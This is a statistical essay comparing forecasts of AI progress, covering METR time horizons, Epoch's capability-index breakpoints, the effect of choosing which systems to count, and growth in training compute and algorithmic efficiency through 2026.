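Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also asked for the rival curves to be checked against new data, and a good deal of new data has since become available.

The first check was already available when the paper appeared on 9 February 2026. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode published on 3 January, gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes, which is above the single logistic's ceiling. On its own, this was weak evidence against that ceiling, because the interval around the estimate reached well below 3 hours.

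Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ruled out that curve. On 20 February, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours, with the lower end of the interval at 5.3 hours. Even the lowest of Barry's alternative estimates, 5 hours 20 minutes, is well above 3.7 hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The product model allowed for more growth, but its ceiling was still too low. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential, which was at roughly 4 hours in June 2026, until about July. After the reasoning inflection on 6 June, *r* could at most double, and so could *b*, which was already past its midpoint. The model's ceiling is therefore at most four times its June level, or about 16 hours. By November, according to the report Faisal cites, GPT-6 Astra was finishing tasks that take people about a working week.

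METR's original exponential trend was also too low. It reached one month of work, which Kwa and colleagues define as 167 hours, in mid-2029. Counting back from there at one doubling every 207 days gives 2.6 hours in February 2026 and just under 7 hours in November, but the measured values were about 12 and about 40 hours. The single logistic gave almost the same value for February, around 3 hours, so both curves were too low by a factor of four or more.

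The plateau forecast failed. Exponential growth continued as forecast, but much faster than the predicted doubling every seven months. Kwa and colleagues had also given an alternative forecast, based on the 2024–2025 trend, with about an even chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027. They had little confidence in it because it rested on seven systems. It now looks much better than their main forecast, since a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the pace in the same report, would pass one month (167 working hours) in mid-2027.

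This rules out the particular ceilings that Ge and colleagues' curves implied, but it does not show that horizons will never level off. Their general warning that a good fit to past data does not establish that growth is exponential also applies to METR's line.

### Four trends in ability

Moss combined METR's two stages in one item response model instead of fitting a curve to horizons that had already been estimated. In this model, the ability of AI systems follows a trend over release dates. Moss fitted the model directly to the passes and failures, so the forecast includes the uncertainty about each system's ability.

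Ability on this scale corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a linear trend means exponential growth in hours. The power law, *a* + *bt*^*k*, curves upward if *k* is above 1 and downward if *k* is below 1. The saturating trend is an S-curve in ability, so its midpoint comes after half the total doublings, whereas the logistic that Ge and colleagues used is an S-curve in minutes, with its midpoint at half the final horizon.

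The ELPD scores of the four trends were too close to rank them, but the test was undemanding. When only one result is withheld at a time, the same AI system's hundreds of other results still give a good estimate of its ability, whichever trend is assumed. Withholding whole AI systems, especially the latest ones, would have tested the trends more rigorously.

Moss's crossing dates, for a 50% horizon, differ much more than the scores:

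| Trend in ability | Parameters | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

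The three trends without a ceiling give mean dates for a one-month time horizon that fall within ten months of each other, which is less than the width of any single interval. For a 125-year horizon, the mean dates are spread about three times as widely. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

Moss's one-month dates are not directly comparable with METR's, because Moss probably means a calendar month of about 730 hours, while METR means 167 working hours. Under the linear trend, Moss estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could solve a typical 21-minute task 80% of the time, and that AI systems will do the same for a one-month task in February 2029. At 4.3 months per doubling, 21 minutes grows to about 800 hours in those four years, which is much closer to 730 hours than to 167.

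On that assumption, Moss's straight line reaches 167 hours around the end of 2027, a year and a half before METR's. Both analysts assumed exponential growth, and their dates differ mainly because Moss used only METR's newer suite, which leaves out the slow early years. For a horizon of this length, the choice of period affects the date more than the choice between a straight line and a quadratic.

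The required success rate also matters more. If AI systems have to succeed in 80% of attempts at randomly chosen one-month tasks, the date from Moss's linear fit moves from September 2028 to October 2030, and the date from the quadratic fit moves from November 2027 to January 2029.

### Whether older data narrow the choice

Thomas Kwa objected in the comments that METR had measurements going back to 2019, and that some of Moss's trends would fit them badly. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a power law that bends slightly upward would fit the whole period best. The algebra for short series supports the general point, because adding years makes a bend much easier to detect than adding systems does.

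Moss then joined the old and new data and refitted all four trends. The gap between the best and worst scores shrank from about six points to about three. With the older systems included, the data had a kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which every smooth trend fitted poorly. Data covering a longer period help to choose among smooth curves only if one smooth curve describes the whole period, and perhaps none does here. Moss did not fit a line with a break in it, because the programs took too long to run.

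The joined series has its own weakness, because METR did not re-test pre-2023 systems on the larger suite and found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the suite contains. Moss thought the newer data alone were probably the better basis for a forecast, partly because the kink falls roughly where the newer data begin.

In the newer data, the estimated exponent of the power law was above 1, which pointed to accelerating rather than slowing growth within that family of curves. Moss also tried a trend in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior (posterior contraction was close to zero). METR could reject a hyperbola for time horizons measured in minutes because the curve had to match six years of growth, but two years of data were too short to constrain the date at which ability would become infinite.

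### What the newest measurements can separate

One very steep curve that did fail was the superexponential forecast of time horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread noted that the forecast for the end of the year was 4 hours. METR's 80% horizon for the strongest system in Moss's first analysis was 42 minutes.

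Gentler acceleration is much harder to test. Moss's dates imply that the linear trend reaches about 20 hours in November 2026. A quadratic that starts from the same level and meets both of Moss's quadratic dates reaches about 40 hours that month. Two comparisons favour acceleration. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week matches the quadratic, and the 3.6-month doubling time is just below Moss's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the linear trend.

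The new figure only weakly favours the faster-than-exponential curve. It comes from the longer task suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced, and METR's selection of tasks alone can change a horizon by a factor of two, which is as large as the gap between the two curves. An analyst could also keep the exponential trend and refit it with a doubling time of 3.6 months, much as METR's trend continued with a new slope after 2025. But if analysts have to shorten the doubling time again each year, those repeated corrections will be evidence of acceleration.

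Time horizons could still level off somewhere above their present length. Moss's saturating trend almost never reaches one month, and the longest horizon measured so far, 40 hours, is only about a twentieth of that, so no measurement yet contradicts the trend. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best AI systems would reach one month early in 2028. If they do, and METR can still measure horizons that long, Moss's curve will have failed in the same way as the ceilings that Ge and colleagues fitted.

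## Whether progress sped up in 2024: breakpoints and the choice of systems to count

METR's original trend line was too low by 2026, and one explanation is that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI has tested this three times, using different curves and sets of AI systems. Each time it found that progress had sped up, but the date and size of the change depended on the curve and the systems counted.

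### Estimating a breakpoint

The simplest model of a change in pace is two straight lines that meet at a corner:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* · max(0, *t* − τ)

For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), *y* is the score and τ is the date of the breakpoint. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is *b* before τ and *b* + *d* after it. An analyst who doesn't know τ tries many dates and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

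Epoch AI looked for a breakpoint using data on 149 AI systems released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new record and tried 5,000 possible breakpoint dates. The best fit was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 ECI points per year before that date and 15.5 after, a speed-up of 1.85 times. In a bootstrap, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

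The two-piece line scored better than a single straight line on both AIC and BIC. Its AIC was 43.6, against 48.8 for the straight line, which amounts to odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the break. Those odds are probably too high, because a version of AIC for small samples, which penalizes each parameter more when data are scarce, would cut them to between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, depending on whether the analyst counts the size of the noise as a parameter.

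Searching for the date also makes a break look more significant than it is. If growth never changed pace, τ has no true value, and the search finds the date where random scatter looks most like a change in slope. Suppose an analyst tests one date fixed in advance and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If searching all dates is equivalent to three independent tests, the risk rises to 14%. The equivalent number of independent tests is hard to know because neighbouring dates give almost the same fit.

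Epoch AI's two-piece line beat the single line on AIC in 90% of 2,000 bootstrap samples. The result therefore doesn't depend on one or two points, but the samples are all drawn from the original data, so a bend that arose there by chance would carry over into them. A better check would follow Rudebusch's work on GDP by simulating many straight trends with realistic noise, finding the best break in each, and counting how often the improvement is as large as in the real data.

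### A corner, a curve or two separate lines

The April 2024 date for the break is hard to explain if reasoning systems caused the speed-up. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break.

The puzzle probably arises because the model requires the two lines to meet. In a later analysis, with data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting non-reasoning systems and another to the record-setting reasoning systems. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 points per year and the reasoning line by about 14. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A model that allows a change in slope but no jump will therefore tend to place the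 change months before the jump, even if the trend did not change then.

In Epoch AI's September table, 18 AI systems set a new record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The table below compares the least-squares fits of four curves to their scores. The typical miss is the root-mean-square error, in ECI points.

| Curve | Points per year, March 2023 | Points per year, June 2026 | Typical miss | Forecast for mid-November 2026 |
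|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13.6 | 13.6 | 3.0 | 167 |
| Quadratic | 4.6 | 20.9 | 2.2 | 174 |
| Two lines that meet in late February 2024 | 0.7 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 170 |
| Separate lines before and after September 2024 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 1.0 | 168 |

The separate lines fit past scores best and the straight line fits them worst. The highest score by November was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*. The quadratic forecast came closest to this, even though that model fitted past scores worse than both models with a change of slope. This doesn't show that the quadratic is right, because one new record could be a lucky jump. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as results come in, and by November it had lowered GPT-4's score from 126 to 122.

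The acceleration in this table depends on including GPT-4. Without it, a single line rising by 15.8 points per year fits the other 17 records with a typical error of 1.3 points. That line predicts a score of 112 for the best AI system of March 2023, well below GPT-4's 126 and the low end of its interval, 121. So either progress was slow in 2023, or GPT-4 was unusually advanced for its time. Evidence from older systems favours slow progress, because GPT-3.5 scored about 119 in March 2022, also far above the line.

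Estimates of the earlier pace vary widely with the systems counted. The estimate is 8.3 points per year if the data start in December 2021, when scores were rising quickly from a low level. It is about 6 if Epoch AI follows non-reasoning systems until February 2025, by which time reasoning systems had overtaken them, and about 2 if only overall records before September 2024 count. The later pace is 14 to 16 points per year in every version with a break or separate lines. An analyst can therefore say with some confidence how fast the index has risen since 2024, but whether that is twice the earlier pace depends heavily on which systems and dates are used for the earlier period.

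### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested the acceleration more thoroughly, using four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which tests whether an AI system can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Each measure needs a rule for choosing which systems to count. Epoch AI tried four:

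- only systems that set a record on release;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
- the best score available on each day, held flat between records;
- the same daily scores, but with straight lines drawn between records.

The rules matter because developers do not release systems at regular intervals. Counting one point per release gives more weight to busy months, while drawing a flat line between records makes a long gap look like no progress followed by a sudden jump. Drawing a sloped line from each record to the next avoids both problems, but it assumes progress that no one observed.

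Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version of the data. The slowest was a single straight line. The next three were separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems, a line with at most one break, and a line whose slope increases with the logarithm of time. The other four were a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. METR's horizons were already in logarithms, so the exponential fitted to them was a double exponential in the horizons themselves.

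Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, which tests each curve's predictions for systems released after the data used to fit it. The first window ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for time horizons. Before comparing the curves, Epoch AI chose errors over the following six months as its main score, so it could not pick the period that gave the neatest result. It also checked how much each winner depended on particular data by dropping single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

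Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems predicted them best. Reasoning systems started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning systems. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure. The overall conclusions held under all four rules for choosing systems.

The models agree that growth sped up, but not on whether it did so only once or is still speeding up. If it sped up only once, the index keeps rising by about 14 points per year. With a quadratic, the yearly gain keeps increasing, and with a hyperbola it becomes infinite. Johnson's ecological study had a similar pattern, with agreement on one quantity and disagreement on another.

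The separate lines had an advantage that cross-validation could not remove, because Epoch AI divided the systems into two groups after seeing how well reasoning systems performed. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known that such a group was coming. Perron's critics raised the same objection to breaks in GDP. Epoch AI also allowed the smooth curves only to be straight or to accelerate, so the study was a fair test of acceleration against steady growth but could not have found a smooth approach to a ceiling.

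The split between reasoning and non-reasoning systems is also partly a split by date. In the September analysis, Epoch AI classed every system released after GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning system, but only seven of the earlier ones. The two groups overlap for less than six months, during which the reasoning systems were clearly ahead. In December 2024, for example, o1 scored 143 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135. This is good evidence of a jump in scores, but it provides little evidence on whether reasoning systems also improve faster, because there is no separate non-reasoning trend to compare them with after February 2025.

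### The window and the task suite

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the same choices. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives estimates for different starting dates on both the old suite of 170 tasks (version 1.0) and the enlarged suite of 228 (version 1.1), some with 95% intervals.

| Systems released since | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
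| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The time horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Most of this difference comes from the starting date. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 44% on the old suite and 55% on the new one, while switching to the new suite cuts it by about a fifth for systems released since 2023 or 2024.

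The new suite made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of older systems and raising those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in their distribution of difficulty. It re-tested only 14 of the 33 AI systems, so the two trends do not cover quite the same systems. The long-run estimate stayed the same partly because METR kept the old scores for systems from before 2023.

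An analyst who picks 2024 as the starting date because growth looks faster from there is in effect searching for a breakpoint. The window beginning in 2024 is also the shortest, so a few unusual systems can change its slope substantially. METR's estimate since 2023 is 131 days, the same as Moss's 4.3 months.

After METR corrected its fitting mistake in March 2026, Globaia used METR's data from 7 April to estimate a doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, almost the same as before the correction. The correction lowered the newest horizons, which would have lengthened the doubling time, but METR had also added new systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, which would have shortened it.

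Epoch AI searched METR's series for a break and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, about six months after the one in the ECI. It described the two results as consistent. They agree on the direction of the change and roughly on the year, but the dates are too uncertain to identify the cause.

### What could have caused the speed-up

The leading explanation for any speed-up in 2024 is a new way of training AI systems. Reasoning systems arrived at about that time and clearly outperformed other systems released in the same months. But Epoch AI points out that developers began using more computing power to run each system at the same time as they came to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. The label "reasoning" covers both changes, so the trend can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

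Progress may have sped up among non-reasoning systems too. In Epoch AI's table, their best score rose by 3 points per year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and by 11 points per year from then to GPT-4.5, released eight months later. The first rate depends on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. If the speed-up is real, it suggests a cause that affected both reasoning and non-reasoning systems, such as better training data or wider use of reinforcement learning.

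Developers may also have improved their systems most at the tasks the benchmarks measure. A computer can check whether code runs or a mathematical answer is right, so both areas suit reinforcement learning, and the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in them. The speed-up would then be real for such tasks but smaller for work that is harder to check. A single straight line described progress on WeirdML best, which fits this explanation, because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. However, it has only about a year of results from before reasoning systems, so a real break might have gone undetected.

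The agreement between the ECI and time horizons could also come from a shared flaw in measurement. Both use a logistic curve to turn success rates into distances, and people design new tests to separate the AI systems available at the time. If newer tests stretch the scale, progress will seem to speed up on both measures. This is hard to rule out, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI built its mathematics and WeirdML indices with nearly the same item response model and only the mathematics index accelerated.

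Finally, the surge could be temporary. Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but they cannot keep up that rate once it uses a large share. If this explains the surge, the trend should fall back towards its older slope. It had not done so by November 2026, when the ECI record was above the reasoning line and METR's newer suite gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. These data don't rule out a temporary surge, because one could last longer than two years.

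### When the leading developer changes

A record series combines several developers' systems, so it can show a break even when no developer changes pace. Suppose one developer starts ahead and gains 8 points per year, while another starts behind and gains 15. The record speeds up from 8 to 15 points per year when the second overtakes the first. The highest of several straight lines can bend only upwards, so counting only the leading systems makes a finding of acceleration more likely.

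In a November 2026 comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist considered each developer separately and attributed the 2024 speed-up mainly to OpenAI, which then held the record for some time. Anthropic's trend showed no break that year, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Epoch AI's table supports this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points per year from Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then by about 22 points per year until Claude Fable 5.

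METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this second break. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

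In the published part of the argument, Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting a line in two pieces and dividing the second slope by the first. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 AI systems and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Globaia reports that scores in METR's analysis rose by about 15 points per year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

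Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This range is wider than the statistical interval, so the choice of analysis adds more uncertainty than noise does. Including other developers' systems lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR said this figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has since caught up, but is too low if other developers had tuned their earlier systems to these benchmarks.

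The result also depends on whether internal systems, which the public cannot use, are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public systems alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the pace of progress before or after it. When the newest internal systems are included, a single jump no longer explains the results, and the estimated ratio rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

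A jump may still explain part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet systems and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the points quite well. Explanations with and without a jump fit the past year about equally well but imply different progress over the next. If part of the gain was a single jump, progress should continue at only 1.63 times the earlier slope.

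There is less public evidence for METR's explanation of the change. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. A ratio of slopes cannot show how much AI assistance contributed. METR relied on internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. nostalgebraist suggests instead that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Both companies' slopes roughly doubled once, and nobody credited coding agents with the speedup in 2024, because they were not yet good enough.

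The size of the ratio matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. The published slopes cannot establish whether it has, because METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold and its alternative analyses fall on both sides.

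## Growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency

Published doubling times for training compute range from 3.4 months to more than three years, even though compute is a physical count and estimates of its growth should depend less on the analyst's choices than estimates for time horizons or ECI scores. Most of this range comes from differences in which AI systems and years the analysts included. The choice of curve explains little of it, because nearly all the analysts fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute.

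### A boom and an apparent stall

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* covered 15 AI systems, chosen because they were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. From 2012, the compute used to train these systems doubled every 3.4 months. It rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, which recognised images, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. These two systems almost determine the rate by themselves, since a 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, and 18 doublings in the five years between them is one about every 3.3 months.

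Some influential results used little compute, and OpenAI listed these separately and left them out of the trend. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language systems, which needed roughly a 20,000th of AlphaGo Zero's compute. The 3.4-month doubling time therefore applies to projects that used unusually large amounts of compute and may not hold for AI research in general.

Lyzhov replied in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. To stay on OpenAI's trend line, a developer would have needed about 100 times the compute used to train GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

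Neither rate lasted. Training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 (May 2020) and about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (March 2023). Extrapolating from GPT-3 at OpenAI's rate overestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of 14, while using the rate Lyzhov measured underestimates it by a factor of more than 35.

### Counting AlphaGo Zero's practice games

Both the boom and the stall depend heavily on how analysts count the compute of AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* put each at more than 10²³ operations, over ten times as many as any earlier system. A later Epoch AI table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master, at least 150 times fewer. The lower figures probably leave out most of the compute, which went to simulated games the systems played to generate training data.

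With the lower count, AlphaGo Zero used 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, which implies a doubling every 5.8 months. A Google translation system from September 2016 then holds the record at the end of 2017. GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute as that system, compared with only 1.5 times the old figure for AlphaGo Zero, so growth no longer appears to stall. OpenAI's fast rate still holds over a shorter period, because the translation system used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet just four years later.

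Either count can be right. An analyst interested in what developers spend should include the games, while one comparing AlphaGo Zero with systems trained on existing text might leave them out. The same problem arises with reasoning systems, which learn partly from their own attempts. Although compute is measured in physical units, analysts still have to decide which operations to include in the total.

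### One trend or several

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. To qualify, a system usually had to be highly cited, historically important, a major advance in performance or in notable use. They divided the data into three trends:

- until 2010, compute doubled every 21 months;
- from 2010, the compute of regular systems doubled every 5.7 months;
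- from late 2015, a separate group of large-scale systems started about 100 times higher and doubled every 9.9 months.

Starting the second trend in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly changes its slope. The third trend depends more on judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection. They set it at 0.76 standard deviations above the average of systems from around the same time, on a logarithmic scale. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 increases the group from 20 systems to 32 and lengthens its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The slope is fairly robust to this change, but the check does not test whether there are two separate trends, and Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction.

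When all systems were fitted together, the doubling time was 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017, close to OpenAI's figure, and 4.5 months from then until February 2022. For the whole period it was 5.7 months, slower than in either part. This is possible because the two shorter lines don't have to meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the two-part fit includes a 20-fold drop between them. Reporting only the two slopes would make growth look faster than it was.

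### What counts as a frontier system

By 2024, Epoch AI had more than three times as many compute estimates. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* compared a simple exponential with three alternatives: a change of slope, a change of slope with a jump, and a hyperbola.

The best-fitting curve depended on which systems were included. For all 333 notable systems, the simple exponential had the best BIC score, with growth of 4.1 times a year. The hyperbola was less than three points behind, so these data alone barely distinguish the two. For systems that ranked among the ten largest on release, both curves with a break beat the simple exponential by about 40 points, the hyperbola did worst, and growth slowed around 2018.

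The recent growth rate also depends on whether the fit includes the AlphaGo systems, which Epoch AI still counted at their higher compute values. Without them, the training compute of the ten largest systems grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after the slowdown. Including them changes the factor to 3.3 if the trend lines before and after the slowdown have to meet, or 4.4 if the fit allows a jump between them.

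The number of systems in the top group matters much less. Epoch AI varied it from 5 to 20, and its estimate of average growth since 2010 stayed between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year. But when it applied the 0.76 threshold from 2022 to the same data, the estimate fell to 3.7 times a year.

Training compute for language systems grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024, largely because these systems began far below the largest game-playing systems and caught up. After mid-2020, compute for the ten largest language systems grew by a factor of about 5 a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate for the top five since 2020, and Epoch AI's 90% interval is 4 to 6. For notable systems of all kinds up to September 2025, Epoch AI gives a factor of 4.4 a year in its headline and 4.7 in its table of results.

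The table below converts the main estimates to the same units and extends each for five years.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, selected large systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× | 205,000× |
| Lyzhov, largest runs, 2018–2021 | over 36 months | under 1.3× | under 3.2× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems, 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4× | 1,700× |
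| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | 67× |
| Epoch AI, notable systems, 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× | 1,200× |
| Epoch AI, ten largest, 2010–2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3× | 4,200× |
| Epoch AI, ten largest since 2018, without AlphaGo | 5.8 months | 4.2× | 1,300× |
| Epoch AI, ten largest since 2018, with AlphaGo | 7.0 months | 3.3× | 390× |
| Epoch AI, notable systems, 2010–2025 | 5.4 months | 4.7× | 2,300× |
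| Epoch AI, five largest language systems, 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× | 3,100× |

The two most extreme estimates come from short periods and few systems. The estimates that start in 2010 all lie between 1,200 and 4,200, although they use different datasets and selection rules. They differ by at most a factor of 3.5 over five years, which is a modest disagreement compared with those about time horizons.

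An analyst in mid-2020 could have made a useful forecast from the longer series. According to Epoch AI, data up to then show training compute growing 3.2 times a year for notable systems and 6.9 times a year for frontier systems. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, respectively, for the largest system at GPT-4's release. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between these two forecasts.

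### Many of the counts are estimates

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, describes two main ways to estimate training compute that developers have not published. Analysts can calculate the number of operations from a system's design and the amount of training data, or multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of that speed used. Epoch AI grades its confidence in each estimate. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate "speculative".

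Independent errors largely average out in a long series, but a shared error in the newest estimates would not. If the estimates for all the systems at the end of a five-year series were too high by a factor of 3, growth that looked like 5 times a year could really be about 4 times a year. If they were too high by a factor of 31, it could be 2.5 times a year.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to systems with known compute and uses it to estimate how much compute another system would have needed to get its score. For leading language systems from 2024, it used only comparison systems about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 or better. If a developer had found a much more efficient method, this procedure would count the improvement as extra compute. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how compute affects benchmark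 scores, since the estimates are based on an assumed relationship between the two.

Missing systems are harder to correct for. Epoch AI names Grok 4, released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run should have used more than eight times as much by November 2026. The data can't distinguish a slowdown from greater secrecy.

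### Effective compute has to be inferred

Developers also learn to do more with each operation. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, researchers say that it has doubled *effective compute*. Let *C* be physical compute and *q* the efficiency of current methods relative to some base year. Effective compute is *qC*, and the loss formula becomes

*L* = *E* + *A*/(*qC*)^α

Analysts cannot measure *q* directly, so they have to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match today's loss, usually at a scale where nobody tried them. Compute and efficiency have also risen together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

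Suppose compute grows fivefold each year and the part of the loss above the floor *E* falls by 12.4% a year. The table shows what this implies for three similar values of α.

| α | Growth in effective compute | Growth in efficiency | Time for the required compute to halve | Share of progress due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 27× a year | 5.5× a year | 4.9 months | 49% |
| 0.05 | 14× a year | 2.8× a year | 8.0 months | 61% |
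| 0.06 | 9× a year | 1.8× a year | 13.9 months | 73% |

All three rows give exactly the same losses. To choose among them, the analyst has to estimate α separately, which requires AI systems trained with very different amounts of compute at about the same time.

Ho and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared many versions of the formula by cross-validation. Their main estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. The values in the hypothetical table span almost the same range, so fairly small errors in α would be enough to produce an interval that wide.

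Over five years, efficiency grows 20-fold if it doubles every 14 months and 4,100-fold if it doubles every 5 months, a difference of a factor of about 200. Epoch AI's interval for growth in physical compute, 4 to 6 times a year, gives 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold growth over the same period, a difference of a factor of less than 8. The efficiency interval covers 95% and the compute interval 90%, but that explains little of the gap between their widths.

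### The gain depends on the scale

The formula assumes that an innovation saves the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed important innovations from small AI systems and measured how much performance suffered. These innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency, and others described in the literature accounted for less than another 10-fold. The combined gain was under 100-fold, whereas earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

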